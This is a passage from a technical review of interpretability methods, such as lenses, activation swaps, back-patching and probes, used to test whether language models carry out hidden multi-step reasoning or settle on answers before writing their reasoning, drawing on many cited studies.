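Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a more direct test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, replacing the neurons of its feed-forward networks with 30 million features. Each feature becomes active for a particular kind of content, often a recognisable concept. They then diagrammed how the active features influenced one another. In the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features that promote saying a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promoted "say Austin".

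They tested the diagram by suppressing groups of features in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely intact. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

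This is strong evidence that Texas influenced the answer, because the edit didn't touch the word "Dallas" and the new answer was the capital of the inserted state. The diagram also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The case shows that hidden two-step reasoning can occur, but not how common it is, because Lindsey and colleagues chose it from their successes. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

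### Swaps with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens made it practical to repeat such swaps across many questions, because it supplies a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". When the Anthropic researchers exchanged the "spider" and "ant" components of Claude's vectors, it answered "6". They ran the same test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

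Swapping "spider" and "ant" could change the answer without the model looking up the number of legs, if the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier. If that swap had worked by inserting the answer directly, both edits should have worked at the same depth.

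The researchers also tested the same edit on different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. One direction seems unlikely to contain the right answer to every question, so the better explanation is that the model looks up each answer later.

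The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, especially when the concept was a number. In those cases, the model may not use the concept, or it may use a version that the lens direction doesn't match. A 70% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude uses the bridge.

The researchers also looked for the bridge without the lens, by averaging vectors from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split this average into a part that Jacobian lens directions could reproduce and a remainder that held most of its variation. Swapping the first part redirected 61% of answers, and swapping the remainder redirected 28%. When they held the lens directions for the bridge at their original values, swapping the remainder redirected only 6%. Most of the remainder's effect apparently came from later layers rebuilding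 the concept in a form the lens can read.

### One readable copy that matters and one that doesn't

The same word can be readable at two tokens but affect the model's answer at only one of them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows this in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The experiments cover only the questions the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US cities and their state capitals and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere and their national capitals.

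At the city token, the state appeared among the Jacobian lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, and the country from layer 15. With the logit lens, the state appeared only from layer 22 and the country from layer 24. "Texas" also became readable at layer 23 on the last token, "is", three layers before "Austin". Someone who looked only at the last token would probably conclude that the model carries "Texas" there and then looks up its capital.

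Swaps gave a different result. The table shows how often each edit produced the capital of the new state or country. The edits at the city token used layer 21 for US questions and layer 18 for the others.

| Edit | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city token, Jacobian lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| State or country at the city token, logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
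| Name of the city at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last token, best result at any layer | 8% | 22% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0% |

Swapping the state at the city token worked as often as copying the whole vector from a prompt about another city, and more often than swapping the city's own name. At the last token, replacing "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas question made the model answer "California" rather than "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy of the state at the last token.

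The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second, because a swap can fail even when the model uses the concept. In prompts that asked for antonyms, swapping the word using Jacobian lens directions almost never worked, but copying its whole vector from another prompt worked 80% of the time, so the vector held information that the lens direction didn't capture. The lookup could likewise use "Texas" at the last token in a form that the swap misses.

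### The handoff

Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on the layer at which it is made. Zahedi and colleagues copied the city token's vector from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt, one layer at a time. This changed the answer only up to layer 24. Copying the last token's vector changed the answer only from layer 25 on. They call this transition the handoff.

The model produces its answer from the last column, so changing the vector at "Dallas" doesn't affect the answer once the last column has read the information it uses from there. An edit that fails at layer 28 therefore shows only that the model was no longer using the copy of Texas in the "Dallas" column by that layer. It may have used Texas earlier.

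The handoff shows when the model uses information, which a readout can't do. "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" from layer 6, but the answer still depended on that column at layer 24. In prompts that gave a country and asked for its capital, the handoff came at layer 22, three layers earlier than in the city questions. The country prompts also included five worked examples and had a different format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the city questions' additional lookup, as Donders's method would require.

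Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar time limit by supplying the bridge instead of replacing it. Shi took the model's own vector for an entity from a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. Inserting the vector in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy on the second hop from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% that models reached when the question named the entity outright, but inserting it in late layers failed.

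Shi then taught models new facts by fine-tuning. A model that had learned a person's new citizenship could state it, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often still named the old country's. Inserting the vector for the new country raised one model's accuracy on these questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The model could evidently look up a country's head of state, but fine-tuning had not put the new country where that lookup could use it.

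### Back-patching and running out of layers

Biran and colleagues suspected that the bridge often arrives too late, and they tested this with a method they call back-patching. They took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts, recorded a token's vector at one layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at a lower layer for the same token. The layers in between then processed it a second time. If Lennon emerges above the layer that stores marriages, moving the vector back below that layer gives the model another chance to retrieve his wife's name.

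They tried every combination of a higher and a lower layer and counted a question as fixed if any combination gave the right answer. The number of combinations in the table follows from the number of layers.

| Model | Layer pairs | Fixed at source entity | Fixed at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
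| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

Choosing the best pair separately for each question, after seeing the answer, inflates these figures. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, at least one of 496 pairs would succeed for 1 − 0.999^496 ≈ 39% of questions, and at least one of 3,160 for 96%. Real pairs are far from independent, since moving a vector from layer 20 to 10 has much the same effect as moving it from 21 to 10. Chance is unlikely to explain all the successes, because Pythia 6.9B had a higher rate at the source entity than LLaMA 3 70B with less than a sixth as many pairs.

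The same rule explains why back-patching appeared to do no harm. Accuracy stayed at 100% on questions that a model already answered correctly, but a question counted as correct if even one of several hundred edits left the answer intact. A fairer test would choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and apply it to the rest. Zahedi and colleagues ran this check on swaps in their single-lookup prompts, and the success rates changed by at most five percentage points. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical method, because no one knows in advance which layers to choose.

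Where back-patching succeeded gives some support to the idea that models run out of layers. At the last token, it worked best from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if a result had formed in too late a layer. At the source entity, it worked best from fairly low layers, which looks more like a second attempt at the first lookup. Total depth is not the only constraint, since LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, also fails on such questions.

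### When the bridge wins

A model can also fail a two-hop question by giving the intermediate answer, or bridge, instead of the final one. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) tested LLaMA 2 7B on 568 questions about family relations, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Here the bridge is Maria and the right answer is Leopold. The model gave the right answer for 52.3% of the questions and the bridge for 42.4%. For the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the mother and named the first person's own spouse.

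The column for "mother" explains this. Up to that word, the prompt is identical to "Mozart's mother is", so the column's upper layers prepare the output "Maria". When the last token draws on those layers, the score for "Maria" rises sharply. In the failures, this happened at around layer 28, and the model's last layer is layer 31. The remaining layers raised the score for "Leopold", but they raised the score for "Maria" more.

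Yu and colleagues say that this partly agrees with the account of Biran and colleagues. Both accounts attribute the errors to a bridge that arrives late, but Biran and colleagues think the second lookup doesn't happen, while Yu and colleagues think it happens and the bridge outranks its answer. Biran and colleagues' data give some support to the competition account. In a third to two-thirds of the questions that models got wrong, Patchscopes found the right answer at the last token at some layer, although false hits may account for part of this. Gemma's errors on the city questions also fit, since most of them gave the state or country, such as "Florida" for Tampa. Suppressing the bridge at the last token could help separate the two accounts. If "Leopold" then became the top answer, the model had already retrieved him.

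Yu and colleagues' remedy is back attention, a small trained component that lets a low layer attend to vectors from higher layers, after which the model runs again. With this component at layer 6, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. In the Mozart example, the component mainly brought information from layers 27 to 30 of the "mother" column into the last column. These results fit the diagnosis well, and back attention, unlike back-patching, doesn't require choosing the best layers for each question. But the baseline is the original model, so training on similar questions may account for some of the gain.

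### Unnatural vectors and parallel routes

An edit can produce activations that no ordinary text would. Zahedi and colleagues' two-hop swaps added four times as much of the new state as they removed of the old one. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, and needed stronger edits to replace Texas with places that weren't US states. Comparison with a random edit of the same size can show that size alone doesn't explain the result, but not that the model would treat a naturally occurring "California" the same way. Copying a whole vector from a real prompt avoids exaggerated values, but also brings in everything else the vector contains.

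Backup pathways create the opposite error. If a researcher removes "Texas" in layer 10, the model may work it out again from "Dallas" in layer 12 and still answer "Austin". The edit seems to show that the model didn't need "Texas". Removing "Texas" from every layer and token where it might reappear reduces this risk, but is also more likely to damage the model more generally.

A model can also use a direct route and a two-step route at the same time, and the top answer alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. Suppose the two-step route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin's score and a memorised link from Dallas adds 5. Replacing Texas with California moves the 3 points to Sacramento, but Austin still wins by 5 to 3, so the swap counts as a failure even though the model uses Texas. If a stronger edit doubles the contribution of the two-step route, Sacramento wins by 6 to 5 and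 the swap counts as a success, even though the memorised link contributed more to the original answer.

For cities outside the US, Gemma may recall the capital directly from the city, without using the country. In 77% of these questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country, as it would with a memorised link between city and capital. Yet swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of the answers. Gemma can clearly get from the country to its capital, but an edit of strength 4 can't show how much it relies on that route without the edit. Repeating the swaps at strength 1 and measuring how far each capital's score moves would give a better estimate.

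## Tests on models whose hidden steps are known

When a lens shows "Texas" inside Gemma, no one can check independently whether the model worked out Texas on its way to "Austin", so researchers can't measure how often such readings are misleading. They therefore train a small model from scratch on invented facts, so that they know every correct intermediate answer and everything the model has seen. They can then look for misses, where the model takes a step that the readout doesn't show, and false alarms, where the readout shows a step that the model didn't take or didn't use.

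### What researchers can know in advance

A good test uses invented facts, gives each question a fixed number of hops and keeps the test questions out of the training data. The model then can't have memorised a link from the first entity of a test question to its answer.

Other shortcuts can remain despite these precautions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that on long chains, the last few relations in a question can almost determine the answer. Suppose each relation links each of 200 entities to one chosen at random. Some entities are chosen several times and others never, so one relation leads to only about 127 different entities, two in a row to about 94, and ten in a row to about 32. A model can then narrow down the answer without following the chain. The paper prevents this by making each relation a permutation, which never links two entities to the same one, so separate chains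 never merge.

A model can also learn a direct route to answers it has never seen. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes work by Lin and colleagues on a model trained on single facts and on mapping each bridge entity to itself. The model learned to answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a direct link from the first entity to the answer. So even with invented facts, where researchers know the correct intermediate answers, they need interventions to find out whether the model uses them.

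### Four lookups in order

The clearest success for stage inference comes from Yao, Du and colleagues' *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). They invented 500 people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to people in the next tier through 20 relations. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on all these facts, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and their answers, and tested it on new combinations of the same facts.

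In a model that had learned to answer four-hop questions, linear probes could identify every bridge entity and the answer at the last token before the reply, but they did poorly at other tokens. To find out when the model used each entity, Yao and colleagues replaced the last token's vector, one layer at a time, with a vector from another question. For the first hop, they chose a question with a different first bridge entity but the same later entities and answer, so any harm to the model's performance couldn't come from importing a different answer.

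Changing the first bridge entity did the most harm in layer 1 and very little in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in still higher layers. The model was looking up one person after another, in the order of the hops.

It learned to do this only after training on a very large number of questions. The table shows the smallest training set that Yao and colleagues found sufficient, though they tried only one size for two hops.

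| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| Four | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

Training on a million four-hop questions gave an accuracy of only 6.3%. Starting with two-hop questions and gradually adding longer ones reduced the number of four-hop questions needed to 100,000. Allowing only one relation in each of the first two positions reduced it to 20,000, so the main difficulty was the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of facts in a chain.

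Yao and colleagues also prove that longer chains can require more layers. If the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting person, then for some sets of relations a chain of *k* hops needs at least

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

layers, where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the length of the vectors and *H* the number of attention heads per layer. For GPT-2 small with 32-bit numbers, the denominator is 8 × 32 × 768 × 12, or about 2.4 million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution to a four-hop question, and the evidence for successive lookups comes entirely from the experiments.

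### A readable bridge that the model doesn't use

Earlier work on two-hop questions had found a false alarm. Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on questions made of three tokens: a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation. After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. It approached perfect accuracy on these only after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

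In the fully trained model, the lower layers found the bridge and stored it at the first relation's token by layer 5. The upper layers combined it with the second relation to find the answer. In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same division in another eight-layer model, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They replaced the bridge's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. They also replaced the second relation's vector with one from a question that had a different answer, so that it couldn't already contain the right answer. During training, the model's accuracy after these replacements rose along with its accuracy on new questions. Early in training, the same entity had incompatible vectors in different contexts.

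The logit lens doesn't show this change. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge was already prominent at layer 5 when the model had only just fitted its training questions. At that point, changing the vector had very little effect on the answer, and the model was probably recalling most answers from memory.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, measured how common such readings are. When the first hop was a fact that the model had also seen in two-hop training questions, the logit lens found the correct bridge in 92.1% of cases during the memorisation phase and 98.8% once the model could answer new combinations. They also inserted the bridge's vector into a different question to see whether the model would apply that question's second relation to it. The model almost never did so in the memorisation phase, but did later. The lens alone would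 therefore have given a researcher nearly the same evidence of reasoning before and after the model learned to reason.

The bridge is readable so early because the models also learn single facts, in which the question is just the starting entity and first relation, and the answer is the bridge. The second relation comes later, so the first relation's vectors are identical for one-hop and two-hop questions, and the model has to prepare the bridge there in both cases. For the same reason, the model prepared "Maria" in the column for "mother" in Yu and colleagues' Mozart question. Researchers can check for this in natural questions by cutting the text off at the token where they found the bridge. If the model would often output the bridge next, finding it there is weak evidence of a step towards the final answer.

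A model can also form a usable bridge and then fail at the second hop. This happened in both eight-layer models when the second fact had appeared in training only by itself, never as the second hop of a question. Wang and colleagues saw no improvement on chains made entirely of such facts, even after two million training steps. They argue that the upper layers need their own copy of a fact, and that training creates no pressure to store one there unless the fact appears as a second hop. Balesni and colleagues found a similar failure in large models taught separate invented facts.

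Two remedies support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that both halves could use the same stored facts, and the model then generalised to all types of two-hop question. Venuto and Venuto kept the ordinary design but repeated every fact with a placeholder token in front, which moved the fact to the position of a second hop and also closed the gap. Repeating only the facts missing from the two-hop questions didn't work, so the model also had to be trained on the other facts in the new format.

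### Intermediate results in continuous thoughts

Models such as Coconut feed hidden vectors back as continuous thoughts, so researchers can look for intermediate results in successive thoughts as well as in successive layers. CODI, another such model, trains in two modes, writing out its steps in one and producing a fixed number of thoughts in the other. Training pushes the vectors just before the answer to be similar in both modes.

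*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used a calculation whose intermediate results are all known to test small CODI models with six thoughts. At each step, the model has to multiply the previous result by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

On two-step problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 36% to 71% across the six thoughts. The researchers then swapped vectors between problems with the same last input but different intermediate results. A swap at the marker before the first thought produced the other problem's answer in 90% of cases. The rate was 72% at the second thought, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth, although a probe could still read the intermediate result there.

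A different intervention suggests that the late copies were partly redundant rather than unused. When the answer position could read only the second thought, and none of the others or the markers around them, accuracy was 97%. When it could read only the sixth, accuracy was still 28%, compared with 4% when it could read none. Editing an early thought also affects the later thoughts computed from it, but editing a late one leaves the earlier copies intact, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a copy is useless.

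In three-step problems, both intermediate results usually appeared in order. In problems with four to 31 steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. In a seven-step problem, for example, at least four of the six were not.

The model may not have needed the earlier results, so these gaps are not necessarily misses. For example, multiplying the previous result by 25 and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 if that result was even and 25 if it was odd, so nothing else about it matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so discard some information about the previous result. The model can therefore often get the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of what came before.

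The study tested this explanation by replacing 50 with prime numbers such as 41, for which no step discards information. The last intermediate result also disappeared from the thoughts. Accuracy fell too, from 44% to 9% averaged over inputs of up to 32 numbers, while a model that wrote out its steps scored 100% in both cases. The lens probably found no steps with 41 because the model mostly failed to perform them, but it probably did miss some steps that the model performed with 50. Restoring thoughts from a normal run partly repaired runs in which the researchers had altered an early input, so the thoughts carried information about early inputs even though the lens could not read any early results.

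Readings of the same calculation can also differ greatly between similar models. The lens revealed all the intermediate results of a five-step problem in a three-layer transformer trained only on final answers, without continuous thoughts, but almost none in a five-layer version. The deeper model may have stored them in a form the lens missed, or it may have used another method.

### Control models without the supposed mechanism

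Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether readable intermediate results in a model's thoughts are evidence that feeding the thoughts back lets the model reason step by step. For comparison, they built similar models that lack this feedback. They trained versions of GPT-2 small separately on grade-school arithmetic and on puzzles that require following links through a graph.

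The main control, Pause-as-Thought, uses Coconut's format and its staged training, in which thoughts gradually replace written steps. But each thought position receives a learned token that is the same for every question, instead of the vector from the previous thought, so results can't return from the top layer to the bottom one. A second control keeps Coconut's feedback but draws about 30% of its training updates from a stage other than the current one. Two more controls, an ordinary GPT-2 and one trained to write out its steps, have to process thought positions they never saw in training.

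For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens at each thought position and checked whether the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the reference solution.

| GPT-2 version | Feeds thoughts back | Positions with a correct result | Accuracy | Accuracy with thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-Thought | No | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | Yes | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
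| Coconut, disturbed training | Yes | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | Yes | 41.5% | 41.8% | about 25% |
| Trained to write steps | No | 28.2% | 41.9% | – |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | No | 0.4% | 1.4% | – |

Pause-as-Thought had the most correct readings, although it can't feed its thoughts back and was the least accurate of the trained models. Readable results are therefore not evidence that a model uses feedback. Pause-as-Thought may still have computed these results, because it has the same layers as Coconut and could calculate some steps within them.

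The results also rarely appeared in the right order. In CODI, the first position matched the first step of the solution in 64% of problems, but the third position matched the third step in only 15%, and the fifth position matched the fifth step in 3%. Short problems may explain part of the decline, since a three-step problem has no fifth step to match.

On the graph puzzles, Coconut's developers had interpreted its thoughts as a search that explores several branches at once and gradually narrows to the right one. Pause-as-Thought showed the same pattern. By the fourth thought, it ranked a correct branch first in 97% of cases, compared with 93% for Coconut.

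Removing the thoughts barely changed accuracy on these puzzles. Coconut's fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at about 80%. A model might switch to another route when its thoughts are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also tested the thoughts while they were present. They ran the model on a different question and copied in vectors from the original run. Copying the prompt's vectors largely restored the original output, but copying the thoughts' vectors didn't restore it at all. The thoughts contributed very little on these puzzles, despite their search-like pattern. Greatly amplifying the directions to which the answer was most sensitive could still change the answer, but such an edit may produce vectors that never occur naturally.

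In arithmetic, most of the models needed their thoughts, though the version of Coconut with disturbed training did better without them. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, intervened on one thought at a time in Coconut and CODI and found that some thoughts had more effect than others.

Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model, and found an even worse match between readings and ability. In the original Llama, which had no training on thoughts, the lens found a correct result at 30.7% of positions, but the model solved only 7.7% of the arithmetic problems. In Coconut with disturbed training, the lens found one at 9.0% of positions, and the model solved 51.7%. If we take the readings as signs of successful calculation, most of the original model's must be false alarms. The better model probably did most of the arithmetic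 outside its thoughts, since removing them lowered its accuracy by only about two points, so its low figure doesn't prove that the lens missed many steps.

### From small models to large ones

One well-understood false alarm is enough to show that a readable bridge doesn't prove reasoning, whatever the model's size. The error rates are much less likely to carry over to larger models. The share of correct readings in the untrained model rose from 0.4% with GPT-2 small to 30.7% with Llama 3.2 1B, and the largest models today are far bigger than either.

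The number of layers per step doesn't carry over either, even between small models. In the eight-layer models, the first lookup took about five layers. In the model that Yao and colleagues trained on four hops, the first bridge mattered mainly in layer 1. Training on longer chains may have forced the model to finish each lookup sooner, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

Small models are also a poor guide to where in a question to look for bridges. Yao and colleagues used questions that name the starting person near the end, and found the bridges only at the last token. The Dallas prompt has a similar word order, but in Gemma 3 4B the copy of "Texas" that mattered most was at the city token.

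The training data may matter more than size. Yao and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grew quickly with chain length in GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found that models generalised sooner when the training data contained more two-hop questions for each single fact. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting its training set. Ordinary text combines some facts very often and others almost never. A large model may therefore reason through the bridge for some questions and rely on memorised answers for others, and the bridge could be readable in both cases.

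A more direct test would use two copies of the same large pretrained model. Researchers could train one on invented facts and enough two-hop questions that it can answer new ones, and train the other to memorise the answers to those new questions. Both copies would then give the same answers. A readout that found the bridge equally often in both could not distinguish reasoning from memory.

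## Answers that are readable before the model has written its reasoning

If a readout finds a model's final answer before the model has written any chain of thought, the model may not have needed one. It could have worked out the answer in its layers while reading the question and then written an explanation that played no part in reaching it. But an answer can also be readable early because the model has guessed, or because the model is about to mention the same word for some other reason.

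### Layers and position in the text

When a model writes out its reasoning, we can measure how early an answer appears by its layer or by its position in the text. Asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, and told to think step by step, Gemma 3 4B writes "Australia" partway through its reasoning. The Jacobian lens already ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model has written any reasoning, but only from layer 25 of 34 onward.

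The columns for the question can't contain anything from the reasoning that follows, so the model took at most 25 layers to make "Canberra" readable at the question mark. This limit no longer applies once the model starts writing. An answer that emerges at layer 5 above the 300th written word may depend on hundreds of earlier passes, so the position in the text is then a better guide than the layer to how much serial work could have gone into an answer.

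### Gemma's answers before its reasoning

The Opera House example comes from Zahedi and colleagues, who also ran the edits on Gemma's two-hop questions. They asked the model to think step by step through 100 questions of each of four types and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They then checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
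|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop (a fact about the country where a celebrity was born) | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial (deduction or keeping track of changes) | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The last column uses a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon for Madrid, to test for accidental hits. If a question had several, Zahedi and colleagues used the one the lens ranked highest. On ordering puzzles, the lens ranked a wrong object first more often than the right one. We would expect this from a lens with no information about the answer, since there are several wrong objects and only one right one.

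The control is weakened because the study dropped the questions that Gemma got wrong. Suppose Gemma guesses at the start and then writes reasoning to support its guess. When the guess is wrong, the final answer is usually wrong too, and the question is dropped. In the questions that remain, the right answer would be readable early and the wrong one would not, even if many of Gemma's original guesses were wrong. This matters most for multi-hop questions, where the study dropped 56 of 100. Checking whether Gemma's wrong answers were also readable early would show whether it usually keeps its first answer.

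### Guesses, candidates, memories and decisions

Even if there is a good reason that "Canberra" is readable before the model writes its reasoning, it could have several roles in the computation, and each role requires a different control.

| What the early "Canberra" could be | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A guess that happens to be right | Include questions the model gets wrong, and compare the early answer's accuracy with that of direct answers |
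| One candidate among several | Check how highly the lens ranks Sydney and Melbourne at the same token |
| A memorised link from the Opera House to Canberra | Swap "Australia" for another country in the question's columns and see whether the answer becomes that country's capital |
| A decision | Replace "Canberra" before the reasoning starts and see whether the final answer changes to match |

Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this part of their study, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show the model uses the early answer.

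Some evidence suggests that these early answers are guesses. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a lens to predict a model's final answer from single hidden vectors, on 12 kinds of task. On general-knowledge questions, the lens often succeeded within the first few words of the reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were correct less often than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to answer directly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression rather than the result of a planned line of reasoning. The lens may also have missed some of what the model had computed.

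An early answer can also be a default that the reasoning later overturns. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is "drive", because the car has to be there, but the model answered "walk" in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden vectors, to look for the recommendation just before Qwen stated it. In the six runs examined that ended in "drive", a very small sample, the readout was "walk" five times, compared with 17% on unrelated text.

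The strongest evidence for early decisions comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes on five small models to predict a yes-or-no answer from the last token before the reasoning. They measured how often a probe scored a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes reached at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most.

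When Cox and colleagues pushed the models' vectors along the probe's direction, the answers flipped more often than with random pushes of the same size. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer, as when a model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than by changing an earlier decision. Stopping the push before the final phrase would help distinguish these explanations. In the one reasoning model they tested, pushing rarely changed the answer.

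They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models could usually answer without their reasoning but still followed it when it supported a different answer, so an answer that a model can give before writing its reasoning can still change.

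### The final answer and the next word

Once the model is writing, the names it mentions are another possible source of error for a probe for the final answer. Just before a model considering several suspects writes "Anna", its vector must contain the information needed to produce that word. If Anna is also the final answer, the probe will detect her name whether or not the model has reached a conclusion.

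Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by looking just before a model names a wrong candidate, when the next name differs from the final answer. They trained two probes of the same design on the same vectors, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. Their main test was a synthetic puzzle with several interchangeable candidates, and they used only the first wrong name that came before any mention of the right one.

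With *K* candidates, chance is 1/*K* for the final answer but 1/(*K* − 1) for the next name, which by design is never the right one. Their measure, the emission gap, compares how far each probe exceeds chance:

gap = (accuracy for next name − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6), or about 70 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is 57.5 points. The probe predicted the next name almost perfectly but found hardly any information about which name the model would finally choose.

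Several controls support this result. A probe trained on shuffled names predicted the next name only 14% of the time, and predictions from random positions in the text were right only 20% of the time, so the signal depends on a name being about to appear. The next name was readable from layer 20 of 32 upwards, but the final answer wasn't readable at any layer tested, so the result isn't limited to the last layer.

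Han and colleagues also planted a signal for the final answer by adding the correct candidate's vector to the model's vector. The probe found the planted answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without planting. The probe would have detected even a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the model could store its answer in a different form.

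In the conclusion of Qwen's reasoning, the final answer became readable suddenly. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer there, the probe was right 18% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before. Researchers who tested only the last position might conclude that the model had made a decision when it was only about to write the word.

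Han and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This time, the probe could use all the reasoning written so far. At one of the two layers tested, it beat its baseline by 63 points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next letter mentioned. Before the model had mentioned any option, the probe already beat the baseline by 40 points on the final answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. This check, which the Gemma study lacked, shows that the probe was tracking the answer the model would give rather than the correct one.

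The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. An attempt to vary the model and the task separately failed because the probes for the next name didn't train reliably on the puzzles.

In another experiment on the puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the vector before one wrong name with the vector from before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed only 0.5% of the time. Evidently, a candidate can be readable and determine the next word while barely influencing the final answer.

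### Why a missing early answer is weak evidence

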